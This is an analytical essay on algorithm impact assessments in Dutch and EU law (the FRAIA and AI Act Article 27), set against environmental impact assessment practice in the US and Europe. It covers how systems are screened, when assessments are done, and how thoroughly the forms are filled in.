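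Article 6(3) then exempts some systems whose use is on the list. A provider may treat such a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person will make. Systems that profile people never qualify, so the benefit model could not use the exemption. Software that summarises a claimant's file for a caseworker might qualify. A provider could easily call it preparatory, even though a summary that leaves out a doctor's letter could change the outcome.

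The provider makes this judgement, and a deployer such as a municipality has no Article 27 assessment to do if it buys a system labelled exempt. Under the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must still document its reasoning before it sells the system and enter the system in an EU database, and it must hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks. But the amendment also removes the summary of the grounds for the exemption from the database entry. Outsiders will be able to see which condition a provider relied on to claim the exemption, but not why it thought the condition applied.

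The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to split systems into parts. A supplier could sell one module that extracts data from applications, another that flags inconsistencies and a third that puts the files in order, and describe each as a narrow task. Regulators could respond as the Court of Justice did to Spain, by considering the parts together, but they would first have to know that the modules belong to the same system.

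As in the Irish bogs, the systems may be separate projects from the start, rather than one project split up to avoid assessment. The same household may be subject to a fraud check by the municipality, a second by the tax authority, and a risk score for debt. Each body assesses only its own system, if it assesses anything, and nobody is responsible for assessing the combined burden on the family.

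### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 27, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A high-risk system already on the market or in use before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

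The protection for existing systems applies to the type and model rather than to each copy. If a company sells a benefit model to one city in November 2027, a second city could buy the same unchanged model in 2029 and, it appears, need no Article 27 assessment until August 2030. Suppliers therefore have a reason to get a first copy into use before the cut-off date and then to leave the design unchanged, even where a change would make the system fairer. First sales could cluster around that date, much as quarries clustered around the five-hectare limit.

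### The Dutch motions

The Netherlands could have closed several of these gaps by making the FRAIA compulsory, since it does not depend on the definition of AI. Members of the House of Representatives tried in 2022, with a motion for a compulsory human rights assessment before a public body uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them. In 2023, members proposed a second motion for the government to publish the results in the Algorithm Register. The Senate also wanted public bodies to repeat the assessments.

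According to Straatman and colleagues, the cabinet answered that all new high-risk AI and algorithms that the government develops must undergo a human rights assessment. This is less than the motions called for, because it is a policy rather than a law, leaves out systems already in use, and does not prescribe the FRAIA. Bodies "can" publish the results but do not have to.

The government has continued to prefer encouragement. Parliament asked whether the law should at least oblige public bodies to use the Register. In September 2025 the state secretary for the interior replied, in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that it was too early for such a duty. The state secretary relied instead on an improved framework of standards that auditors could check. The letter mentions the FRAIA only as one of the instruments that have made officials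 more aware of the risks. Use of the new FRAIA of February 2026 is still voluntary for Dutch public bodies, at least until the European duties begin.

### How many systems get an assessment

The best count of Dutch government AI is in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The Court asked 70 central government organisations to list every AI system they were using, were testing or had stopped using in the previous five years. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

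For each of the 287 systems in use or on trial, the auditors asked the organisation whether it had assessed the risks and which AI Act class it expected the system to fall into.

| | Systems | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment made | 132 | 46% |
| No risk assessment | 81 | 28% |
| Organisation did not know | 74 | 26% |
| Classed as minimal risk | 155 | 54% |
| Classed as limited risk | 60 | 21% |
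| Classed as high risk | 30 | 10% |
| Class unknown | 42 | 15% |

Some of the missing assessments are harmless, because several organisations were still finding out what an experiment would do and others had systems that used no personal data. The gap is harder to excuse among high-risk systems, a third of which had no risk assessment. The 46% figure is also generous, because most of those assessments concerned privacy, some were quick scans, and one of the instruments that organisations named was a business case. The auditors did not check the quality of any assessment, and they did not count algorithms with hand-written rules.

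The organisations estimated the risk classes themselves. Three of them had a system for comparing fingerprints. One classed it as minimal risk, one as limited and one as high. The Netherlands Court of Audit notes that they may have used the systems for different purposes, which would justify different classes. In the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, said that because "the government itself must assess the risks", it has an incentive to choose the minimal class and avoid the requirements.

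The survey cannot show how often organisations acted on that incentive. A minimal-risk share of 54% is consistent with officials playing down the risks, but also with most government AI doing routine work. About two-thirds of the systems had no direct effect on citizens or businesses, and many performed tasks such as transcribing speech or searching internal documents.

Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the Algorithm Register. The 433 include experiments and discontinued systems that did not have to be registered, so the percentage makes the neglect look worse than it was. The Register has since grown, from 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 to 1,000 that summer. By April 2026, according to Digital Government, it had more than 1,300 from over 500 public bodies, and it has since reached 1,424. Nobody has counted how many algorithms Dutch public bodies have in total, so the share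 that is registered is unknown. The state secretary asked the central government's audit service to test how complete and accurate the entries are. In October 2026 Digital Government announced new reports by the service on how the Register and the framework of standards work in practice.

### The case for a narrow screen

The obvious defence of assessing only some systems is that staff have limited time. A lawyer who spends a day assessing transcription software has one day less for the fraud model. One organisation told the Court of Audit that developers spend so much time accounting for AI systems that the work can be paralysing. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, finds that smaller organisations more often lag behind because they have little capacity left to manage the technology after introducing it. American agencies also could not write a full environmental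 impact statement for every action, and trying to do so would make the statements worse.

A rough calculation suggests that this argument has limits. If five people spent the recommended five hours on each of the 287 systems, the meetings would take about 7,200 hours, or a little over four full-time jobs for a year, spread over 69 organisations. Assessing only the 30 systems classed as high-risk would take 750 hours. Preparation and legal research would add considerably to both figures, and a small municipality may have no suitable lawyer. For central government, however, the cost of assessing somewhat too many systems seems small compared with that of the benefits scandal.

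A narrow screen is sensible if it sorts systems well, but the Dutch evidence suggests that it doesn't yet. Public bodies could address this without doing more full assessments by publishing a few sentences of reasons whenever they exempt a system that affects people directly. European environmental authorities already have to give public reasons when they let a project through without a full assessment, which takes them little effort and gives objectors something specific to dispute. The change to the EU database moves away from giving public reasons.

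Proponents avoided environmental assessment where they controlled the description of a project and gained by keeping it below the threshold. Both conditions hold for algorithms, and the threshold is vaguer than a limit of five hectares, which makes a wrong classification harder to prove and an honest mistake more likely. The environmental record therefore supports a fairly confident prediction that more systems will escape assessment by being labelled minimal, preparatory or not AI than by being split up, and that a cluster of systems will enter use shortly before 2 December 2027. The first and main part of this prediction would be wrong if independent auditors reclassified a random sample of the "minimal" systems that affect citizens and found hardly any errors.

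## When the assessment is done

A properly screened project may still get its assessment too late. By the time a highway department begins the environmental impact statement (EIS) for a bypass, its engineers may have drawn the route, its lawyers may have bought some of the land, and a politician may have promised the town a road. The department must still compare alternatives, but it has little reason to choose a different route.

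### Alternatives on paper

The Council on Environmental Quality's *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997) reviews NEPA's first 25 years, drawing on consultations with federal agencies, states, academics, businesses, campaign groups and citizens. Participants said that agencies often began the process too late for it to be fully effective, after planners had already ruled out the main alternatives. The Council collected opinions and looked harder for problems than for successes, so the study does not establish how often this happened. But the Council oversees NEPA and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

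The study also suggests why agencies assessed late. They rarely assessed their policies and often avoided assessing their programmes, because they believed they needed a detailed proposal first and feared that critics would expect microscopic detail. They therefore waited for one, and by the time they had it, they had usually settled on it.

Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, adds that agencies often define a project's objective narrowly. If the objective is "a four-lane road around the town", widening the existing road cannot meet it. Planners may drop greener options informally before the official comparison starts, and the public often arrives too late to suggest others. In *Alternatives*, its guidance note for rural building projects, USDA Rural Development acknowledges that applicants have often fixed the site before the agency becomes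 involved, perhaps because they already own it. The agency tells staff to document the reason, so the resulting assessment explains why the applicant prefers the site but not whether another would do less harm.

Starting an assessment years ahead does not solve the problem if the proponent has already made up its mind. In 1973 Connecticut began a 12-year NEPA process for a new expressway, and the state preferred a 12-mile road that would fill 77 acres of wetland. In 1989 the Army Corps of Engineers refused the permit, partly because the state could damage less wetland by widening the existing highway. The state then started a new EIS. The Council on Environmental Quality presents this as a failure of coordination between agencies, but it also shows that a proponent can hold to its first choice through 12 years of study.

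*Desired but Neglected* (Jiricka-Pürrer, Bösch and Pröbstl-Haider, 2018) reviewed the reports from 100 project assessments in Austria. The comparisons of alternatives had little environmental relevance, and the reports did not properly connect the option of building nothing with a forecast of how the environment would develop without the project. Austrian law partly explains this, because the applicant largely decides which alternatives to consider and only has to present them.

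### A whale hunt promised before the assessment

*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, contains an unusually clear record of an agency that committed itself before assessing the environmental impact. The case concerned the Makah, a people on the coast of Washington state who gave up most of their land in an 1855 treaty and kept the right to hunt whales. They stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. They decided to resume in 1994, when the US government took the recovered eastern Pacific stock off the endangered list.

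The Makah tribe needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission to hunt whales, and in 1995 it asked the US government to request up to five a year. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) warned in an internal report that other tribes might want to hunt too. It did not start an assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). In March 1996 NOAA signed a contract with the tribe, promising to propose the quota and to help manage the hunt. It made the proposal that June but withdrew it for lack of votes.

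NOAA agreed to assess the hunt's environmental effects only after a lawyer for two campaign groups complained in June 1997. It published a draft assessment four weeks after promising one. On 13 October it signed a new contract with the tribe, and on 17 October it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. Opponents of the hunt, including the congressman Jack Metcalf, sued the same day. The Whaling Commission met the next day and soon approved a quota that the United States had requested jointly with Russia.

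Under the rules of the time, an agency had to complete its assessment before making any "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". The judges held, by two votes to one, that NOAA had made such a commitment in the 1996 contract. If the assessment had found significant harm, NOAA would have had to write a full EIS and might have had to break its promise. The majority thought this prospect had very probably slanted the assessment. They noted that NOAA could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the assessment's result.

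Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented, pointing out that nobody had identified an error in the assessment itself. The tribe could not hunt until it had a quota and NOAA had issued regulations, so in Kleinfeld's view nothing irreversible had happened. The assessment and its annexes ran to 200 single-spaced pages of costly expert work, which would have been wasted if the Commission had refused the quota. Kleinfeld compared assessing so early to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple is engaged. He also warned that if courts punish agencies for recording a preference, officials will stop writing their preferences down.

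The two sides were closer in their views than this suggests. The majority accepted that an agency may have a preferred option before it does the assessment, and limited the ruling to the unusual facts of the case. The two sides disagreed about when a preference becomes a commitment.

The court found the damage hard to repair. The majority asked whether officials who had already promised their support could be trusted to look at the matter afresh. It ordered a new assessment and put the burden on the government to show that the new one was objective. Opponents challenged that assessment too, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit found that substantial questions remained.

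### Collingridge's dilemma

Kleinfeld's objection is an instance of a general problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, other parts of society have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting could solve this. He recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse, to limit the damage from mistakes discovered later.

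People's opinions also harden. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024) argue in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* that readers who already have a strong view of a project will pick out the evidence that supports it. Their argument draws mainly on psychology, and they describe the article as a thought piece, so it is weaker evidence than a study of actual decisions. If they are right, a late assessment would have little influence even if the project were still cheap to change. They suggest settling the alternatives at the scoping stage.

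### Assessing plans before projects

The main remedy in environmental practice is strategic environmental assessment (SEA), which applies to the plans and programmes that projects come from. For the bypass, officials would assess the regional transport plan while they could still compare roads with railways or with ways of reducing traffic. The assessment of the road would then cover its route and design. An EU directive adopted in 2001 requires SEA for many public plans and programmes. American agencies can do something similar by writing an EIS for a whole programme. The Bureau of Land Management began combining its land-use plans with EISs in 1979 and had approved 100 of them by the time of the Council on Environmental Quality's study, which estimated the savings at more than $30 million.

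Evaluations of the European directive are favourable overall. Cavoski (2020), in *REFIT of the SEA Directive*, reports that the European Commission judged it fit for purpose after 15 years and credited it with contributing to several environmental objectives. The consultants' *Study to support the REFIT evaluation of Directive 2001/42/EC* also found considerable benefits. However, Cavoski lists the timing of the SEA among the difficulties that member states share, so the SEA can come late even though it is meant to remedy late assessment.

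Austrian practice shows how this happens. Jiricka-Pürrer and colleagues also reviewed 71 SEA reports and found much the same weaknesses as in the project reports. For most of the projects they studied, no SEA existed when the project assessment began. Austria had been slow to put parts of the directive into law, and its authorities revise some plans only every 10 or 15 years. The SEA's result is not binding, and authorities leave part of the comparison of alternatives to the project stage, when the applicant has usually settled the important choices.

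The equivalent for algorithms would be for a city to assess whether to use risk scores in social assistance at all, before it considers any particular model. Neither the FRAIA nor Article 27 provides for this, because both start from a single system.

### The fifteen pilots

The FRAIA was designed for early use, but the pilots of 2023 and 2024 suggest that this was rare. Utrecht University and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of IT specialists within the central government, divided the fifteen projects between them. Each organisation normally had a short intake interview, five hours of sessions and an evaluation based on a standard questionnaire. In Utrecht's pilots, one facilitator led the discussion while another noted which questions people found difficult. One project, on generative AI, was unfinished when the report on the pilots appeared in June 2024.

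Straatman and colleagues found that almost all the organisations tested an algorithm they had already developed or were already using. The teams were checking in retrospect whether they had dealt with the risks. A team can in theory still answer all the FRAIA's questions at that point, but it ends up discussing choices that the developers made weeks or months earlier.

This finding may overstate how late organisations usually do the assessment, because volunteers had to bring a case and an existing algorithm is easier to bring than an idea. But the volunteers were also keener than most and had free expert help, so other organisations may do it even later, or not at all. The volunteers also picked cases they considered good enough, so very risky or controversial algorithms were less likely to appear.

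The pilots provide even less evidence about the effects of assessing late. They were partly meant to teach the method, and the Gilde told applicants that they would not complete a full, in-depth assessment. Utrecht did not normally have access to the completed forms. The facilitators could see that participants valued the discussions, but they could not systematically compare what early and late assessments changed.

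An external developer said that starting earlier is difficult because many matters may not be clear enough in the preliminary phase to answer the questions properly, which creates "a risk of a catch-22". This is Collingridge's dilemma from a supplier's perspective. Several developers also pointed out that they would have to charge the client for the extra time.

Straatman and colleagues think the FRAIA can guide the design of a new project or inform the decision whether to go ahead with a nearly finished one. They recommend guidelines on when to use it, and advise teams to keep updating the document as the project develops. But in a later interview, they said that the FRAIA often remained a one-off exercise. They gave Rotterdam as a better example. The city does a preliminary scan of every algorithm it has or plans to develop, and somebody must sign off on the FRAIA's results. With such a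 routine, an assessment can start before a project has a supplier and a deadline.

In the 2026 version, Gerards and colleagues tell teams to plan the sessions in good time rather than just before a delivery deadline. The advice is sensible, but nothing enforces it, and a team with a delivery deadline has usually already placed an order. The first question in the questionnaire is what the reason for developing the algorithm "has been", which suggests that the decision to develop it has already been made. Other questions cover other types of algorithm and agreements with an outside developer, but a team can use the answers only if it can still change the order or the contract.

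Generative AI makes early assessment even harder. It almost always relies on a model that an outside company has already trained, and Gerards and colleagues note that users generally cannot find out which data the model was trained on. The deployer can still assess its own use early, but it has missed the chance to influence the model.

### Buying a model under Article 27

Article 27 requires deployers to complete the assessment before first use, but they may start it earlier. However, a deployer that buys a system needs the provider's instructions and risk information for several of the required answers, and it typically gets these when the product is finished. It therefore cannot complete the assessment until the provider has made the main design choices, and it has little legal reason to start before choosing a provider.

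The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights during design. This should remove some bad designs early. But a company that sells one model to many cities cannot judge whether a particular city needs a model, or how well its caseworkers already select files.

Suppose that the invented municipality takes 18 months to buy its benefit model:

| Month | Event | What the municipality can still change easily | What it can know |
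|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alderman wants to recover more overpayments | Everything, including whether to use a model | How caseworkers select files now |
| 4 | The council approves a budget that assumes two fewer caseworkers | The type of model and its requirements | Results of similar models elsewhere |
| 7 | The municipality invites bids | Details of the requirements, until bids arrive | What suppliers say they can offer |
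| 11 | It signs a three-year contract | Its own procedures, and whatever the contract allows | The supplier's general test results |
| 12–16 | The supplier connects the model to municipal data and tests it on old files | How many files to select; inputs, possibly for a fee | False alarms among local residents |
| 17 | The municipality does the Article 27 assessment | Oversight, letters and complaints | All of the above |
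| 18 | Caseworkers start using the model | Much the same, with households already affected | How caseworkers and households respond |

Around month 16, the municipality learns that 360 of the 400 people born abroad who were selected are false alarms. In month 7, it could have added a paragraph to the tender documents demanding test results by country of birth and a limit on the difference between groups, but in month 17 it would have to renegotiate the contract. For larger contracts, EU procurement rules also limit such changes, and can require a new tender if the change might have attracted other bidders.

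The municipality could have learned something useful before month 16. At the start, and without a supplier, it could have measured how often its caseworkers wrongly select people born abroad, and considered whether preventing overpayments with reminder letters would be cheaper than finding them with a model.

### Code and concrete

A late assessment can repair more in software than in construction, so a software developer might reply that lateness matters much less for an algorithm than for a road. A finished bridge is expensive to move, but a supplier may be able to remove an input from a model in a day. Removing the population-register gaps, for example, evened out the benefit model's false-alarm rates at little cost. The municipality can also run the model on old files and count its errors before an investigator visits anyone, while a highway department has no such test for a motorway.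 Amsterdam dropped a welfare model after a trial.

But the municipality would have to change more than the model's code. Suppose the contract costs €100,000 a year for three years, payable whether or not the municipality uses the model, and connecting the data costs another €80,000. Two caseworkers have left, which saves €140,000 a year. Ignoring recovered overpayments, the model costs €380,000 over three years and saves €420,000 in salaries. In month 0, before the municipality has committed any money, choosing the model therefore offers a net saving of only €40,000.

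By month 17 the municipality has paid for the data connection and must pay the fees whether or not it uses the model. Using the model now costs nothing extra, while abandoning it means spending €420,000 on two new caseworkers. The model's financial advantage has grown from €40,000 to €420,000, although it makes the same mistakes as before. This calculation rightly excludes money the municipality cannot recover. Officials who also dislike admitting that they wasted €80,000 will be even more reluctant to abandon the model. Code is cheap to change, which helps when a new version can fix the fault, but not when the right answer is to use no model.

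NOAA could have made its promise depend on the assessment, and a municipality can do the same by reserving the right in its contract to cancel without further fees if the assessment goes badly. Using the model would then still cost €300,000 in month 17, so its advantage over hiring two caseworkers would fall to €120,000. The supplier would probably charge more for taking on this risk. The municipality could also keep its caseworkers until the assessment is finished.

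Kleinfeld's complaint about wasted effort is weaker here, because a FRAIA takes about five hours of meetings rather than 200 pages of expert reports. A municipality could do a rough version before inviting bids and go through it again after the test on old files. The first round would deal mainly with whether a model is needed and what the alternatives are, and the second with the model's errors.

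Most municipalities probably won't assess systems early unless someone requires it. Environmental assessments came late because planners wanted a detailed proposal to assess, and became committed to it while working it out. Buyers of algorithms are in the same position, and under Article 27 they also depend on the provider's documents. Most assessments of purchased systems will therefore probably come after the contract is signed. They will lead to better letters, complaint procedures and human oversight, and sometimes to different inputs, but rarely to a different kind of solution or a decision not to use a system.

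The prediction about timing is the firmer of the two, and regulators could test it by comparing the dates of assessments and contracts. It applies less to systems that a public body builds itself. As both provider and deployer, the body can assess the design while its staff are still working on it, although the pilots suggest that many bodies will wait until they have something to test.

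## What gets written down: forms completed without analysis

An assessment that starts early enough can still contain very little thought. Checklist compliance means filling in every section of a required document without doing the analysis each section calls for.

The invented municipality could do this without writing anything false. Under the question about bias in the data, the team could write that the benefit model uses the population register and that staff correct errors in the register every year. This true answer would fill the box, but to answer properly, the team would have to run the model on old files and measure how much more often it wrongly selects people born abroad. Someone who sees only the completed form cannot easily tell that nobody ran this test.

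### Statements that run to hundreds of pages

In environmental practice, checklist compliance usually produces a long document. A consultant who is paid by the proponent and wants another contract has little reason to dwell on the weaknesses of the preferred route. It is safer to describe a wetland at length, because that offends nobody.

Assessment writers also reuse text. Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019), in *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, point out that standard passages make impact statements longer but may free staff for other tasks. The 2022 journal article of the same title compares 1,015 statements from 22 agencies and considers two explanations for copying, that agencies imitate one another and that overworked officials take shortcuts. Copying a summary of a water-quality law that applies to every project is harmless, but using a general paragraph about wetlands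 instead of studying the wetland a project would affect is checklist compliance.

Lawsuits have the same effect, because no agency loses a case for including an unnecessary chapter. *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents* quotes the Council on Environmental Quality's review of NEPA's first 25 years, which found that statements often lacked "meaning" rather than "raw data", and in particular lacked a clear comparison of the options. The statement for the bypass might list the wetland's birds over forty pages without making clear which route would destroy fewer nests.

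Researchers have graded such reports against fixed criteria. Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues (2022) conclude from this work in *Toward NEPA performance* that American statements often fall short of experts' minimum standards. They add that most studies cover only a dozen or two of the thousands of statements written since the 1970s, so the graded ones may not be typical. Barker and Wood examined reports from eight EU countries and found that the share they judged satisfactory rose from about half at the start of the 1990s to about seven in ten by the middle of the decade, evidently as report writers gained experience.

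The figures on length are firmer. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ 2020) found that final statements published from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages without appendices, with a median of 447. The government had intended them to be far shorter. Part 1502 of the older federal regulations normally limited the main text to under 150 pages, or under 300 for projects of unusual scope or complexity. In a companion study of statements completed from 2010 to 2018, the Council found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.5, from announcing a statement to signing the decision.

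In June 2023 Congress wrote the page limits into NEPA. An impact statement may have 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. Appendices and citations do not count towards the limit, so an agency can comply by moving text into an appendix. The agency has two years to finish the statement, but can extend the deadline after consulting the applicant.

Since then, the government has pushed mainly for speed. In early 2025 the Council withdrew its government-wide regulations. Agencies replaced them with their own procedures that summer, and several now require an official to certify that the statement is within the limits. The Department of the Interior set a target of about 28 days for a full statement on some energy projects. A firm page limit could improve the analysis by forcing authors to decide what matters, but 28 days is not long enough to count a wetland's birds for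 a full season.

### Ten completed FRAIAs

The best evidence on what Dutch officials write comes from Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners. The interior ministry commissioned them to evaluate completed FRAIAs and invited dozens of organisations to take part. Five responded, including national, regional and executive bodies. They supplied six privacy assessments and ten FRAIAs, which covered systems from simple decision trees to generative AI.

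All ten teams had used the 2021 version, which has 57 questions in four parts, so the researchers had 570 answers to grade. They rated an answer incomplete if it was missing or irrelevant, or if it left out what the question called for. A sufficient answer named the main points without clearly supporting them, and a complete answer covered everything with reasons a reader could follow. A fourth category, "other", was mostly for text the researchers could not read. They also interviewed the organisations.

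| Part of the FRAIA | Questions | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What (data and model) | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How (use) | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Weighted by the number of questions in each part, about 30% of all answers were incomplete and 47% complete. In four of the ten documents, the teams had answered the great majority of questions fully and with reasons, and Blijden and colleagues rate these documents as high quality. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

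Teams left few boxes empty, apart from some in the second part. The problem was usually the quality of their answers. Several teams replied "very open" when asked how open the organisation could be about the algorithm's workings. Some, when asked how they would communicate about its use, wrote that they would publish it in the Algorithm Register, but did not consider how the people affected would find out. Others answered a question about data quality by naming who checks the data, without giving the result. Many treated bias as a matter of data quality, as the municipality did above, although accurate data can still reproduce a discriminatory practice.

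Three of the ten documents did not make clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve. This undermines the rest of the assessment, because a team that has not defined the problem cannot judge whether the algorithm is necessary or whether a milder measure would work.

The documents differed most in the human rights part. In the good ones, teams named the rights at stake, tied them to specific legal provisions and took the perspective of the person affected. They supported claims of effectiveness with evidence and considered alternatives, including some without technology. In the weak ones, teams covered only some of the rights or gave inconsistent answers. Some justified the algorithm solely as an improvement on the old way of working, which does not establish that it achieves its goal. The necessity test was the step teams most often left unfinished, usually because they had not examined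 alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. The municipality's benefit model failed this test.

Teams also wrote little about what would happen later. One question concerns who is responsible for the algorithm, including after its completion, and six of the ten answers were incomplete because they did not explain what would happen at that stage. Four teams gave incomplete answers about what auditors and regulators could do, and some of these described instead how citizens could complain. All ten fully answered the question about the period of use, which a team can answer by looking up a date. Saying who will check the model in two years' time is harder because somebody has to accept the job.

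Ten documents from five organisations that volunteered cannot establish how good Dutch FRAIAs are in general. Organisations that were ashamed of their work probably did not send it in, so the typical FRAIA may well be worse. The researchers judged only whether answers fitted the questions and each document was consistent. They could not check whether the answers were true, so a false but well-argued answer could get full marks. They also gave credit when an answer missing from the FRAIA appeared in the accompanying privacy assessment, which makes the FRAIAs look more complete than they were. The simplified version of February 2026 came too late for the evaluation and may produce better answers.

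### What developers and users assess elsewhere

Interviews in other countries point to the same weakness. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) arranged 38 interviews for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) about systems used in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. Twenty-six were with organisations that develop or use such systems, and 12 were with outside experts. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 and focused on Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

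None of these 26 organisations assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. One user of a system for researching asylum seekers' countries of origin called it an "unspoken premise" that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum and a fair trial. An organisation that used AI in recruitment had measured bias by gender and age but adopted no new procedure or policy afterwards. A developer had not written internal guidelines on rights because too few customers showed an interest.

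The interviewees also overlooked the rights closest to their work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 research, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments.

These organisations had not yet had to do an Article 27 assessment, and FRA does not claim that they are representative. The interviews therefore provide a baseline for the new law but cannot show whether it works. Many interviewees wanted a template or checklist, and one suggested an AI service that would interview staff and analyse their answers. A template would help a school that has never thought about the right to education, but it would also make it easier to write a suitable sentence about that right without investigating anything.

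### Why one document is too long and the other too short

Environmental statements seem to say too much and FRAIAs too little, probably because of who reads them. Courts read environmental statements, so an American agency that omits something can face a year's delay, while adding a page takes almost no effort. Nobody has to read a FRAIA, so a Dutch team is unlikely to notice any consequence from an omission, and an extra page takes up a busy lawyer's afternoon. Both can neglect the analysis, because the agency is protecting itself against a lawsuit and the team is trying to finish.

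When nobody demands a document, it may be unclear who should write it. *Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) is based on a year and a half of studying a Dutch regulator that was developing AI to select inspections. A manager there recalled that the team and the legal department had each thought the other was handling the risk documentation. The study concerns transparency rather than the FRAIA, but several of the organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem. It was not always clear whom the completed FRAIA was for or how it should be used in a decision.

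Unlike the FRAIA, a privacy assessment (DPIA) is a legal duty, and a regulator can demand to see it and impose a fine. If the explanation is right, the same organisations should write better DPIAs than FRAIAs, and they did. Blijden and colleagues rated all six DPIAs as reasonable to excellent, with reasons given almost throughout. A thorough DPIA could accompany a hastily completed FRAIA, so carelessness alone does not explain the weak FRAIAs.

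Apart from the legal duty, another possible reason the teams wrote better about privacy is that they knew more about it. Officials have had longer to get used to data protection law, and they can consult guidance from the Dutch and European data protection authorities. Most of the five organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. The documents also differed in type, since some of the six were not DPIAs but preliminary scans or forms that the organisations had designed themselves.

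The four good FRAIAs support this rival explanation, since no law required anyone to do them well. Differences between American agencies support it too. The agencies all face the same federal courts, but CEQ found that their statements varied in length, possibly because of differences in management, oversight and contracting. The American privacy impact assessments that Froomkin criticised also show that a duty is not enough, because agencies had to write them but nobody could insist on corrections.

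The two explanations overlap, though, since organisations hired privacy officers and regulators wrote guidance largely because the law required the work. A legal duty probably improves documents mainly by building this expertise, which takes years. If so, Article 27 will not immediately raise rights assessments to the standard of the privacy assessments, which began several years earlier.

In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental impact statements. The ruling may soon provide another test of whether fear of judicial review makes the statements so long. If it does, the appendices should shrink too, even though no page limit applies to them.

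### Canada's scored questionnaire

Dutch officials completing the FRAIA often do not know when an answer is good enough. Straatman and colleagues heard this in the pilots and found that the FRAIA contained no guidance on the question. They also feared that organisations would treat the assessment as a formality. Two years later, Blijden and colleagues found that most organisations were still looking for the same guidance.

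Canada avoids part of this problem by scoring the answers. Since 2020 its federal government has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire with just over 100 questions, many of them multiple choice. For example, if an official judges the effects of a decision to be reversible, the answer adds one point to the risk score, while "irreversible" adds four. The official can explain the choice in a text box, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

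The risk points add up to a raw score. Other questions cover safeguards, such as consulting experts or documenting how staff test the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points has its raw score reduced by 15%. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I covers results up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

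Suppose a Canadian department assesses a benefit model, with invented round numbers for the maximum scores:

| | First draft | With one more safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk points, out of 200 | 110 | 110 |
| Safeguard points, out of 100 | 78 | 80 |
| Deduction | 0 | 16.5 |
| Final score | 110 (55%) | 93.5 (47%) |
| Impact level | III | II |

Two points for a documented procedure move the system down from Level III, where people must be involved in decisions, to Level II, where it may decide without them. Yet the model may produce as many false alarms as before. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) warns of this gap between measured impacts and actual harm.

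The score has an advantage over the FRAIA because it fixes certain consequences in advance. A department that reaches Level III must do more than note the risk before proceeding. It must also publish the results, so outsiders can dispute an implausible choice.

Compliance is hard to judge. In 2024, Canadian researchers led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried, when the government's website held only 18 published assessments. The rule doesn't cover every tool on the list, since some predate it or play no part in decisions about individuals. The gap is wide enough to suspect that some assessments are missing, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the tools the rule covers.

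### The conversation behind the form

Defenders of the FRAIA can reply that the written document is a poor measure of the assessment's value. A team may have a thorough discussion but record it in a few words because the person typing is tired or the text box is small. Blijden and colleagues take this view. All the organisations they studied said the FRAIA had started ethical discussions that had previously happened much less or not at all, and two were recruiting a data ethicist. The researchers also point out that one or two specialists can write an excellent document in an organisation where nobody else has thought about the matter.

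The earlier pilots support the reply. Straatman and colleagues report that participants who had doubted the FRAIA's usefulness were always positively surprised afterwards. One organisation said that just writing the sessions down "does not seem to do justice to the conversation". Another found issues that needed action even outside the project.

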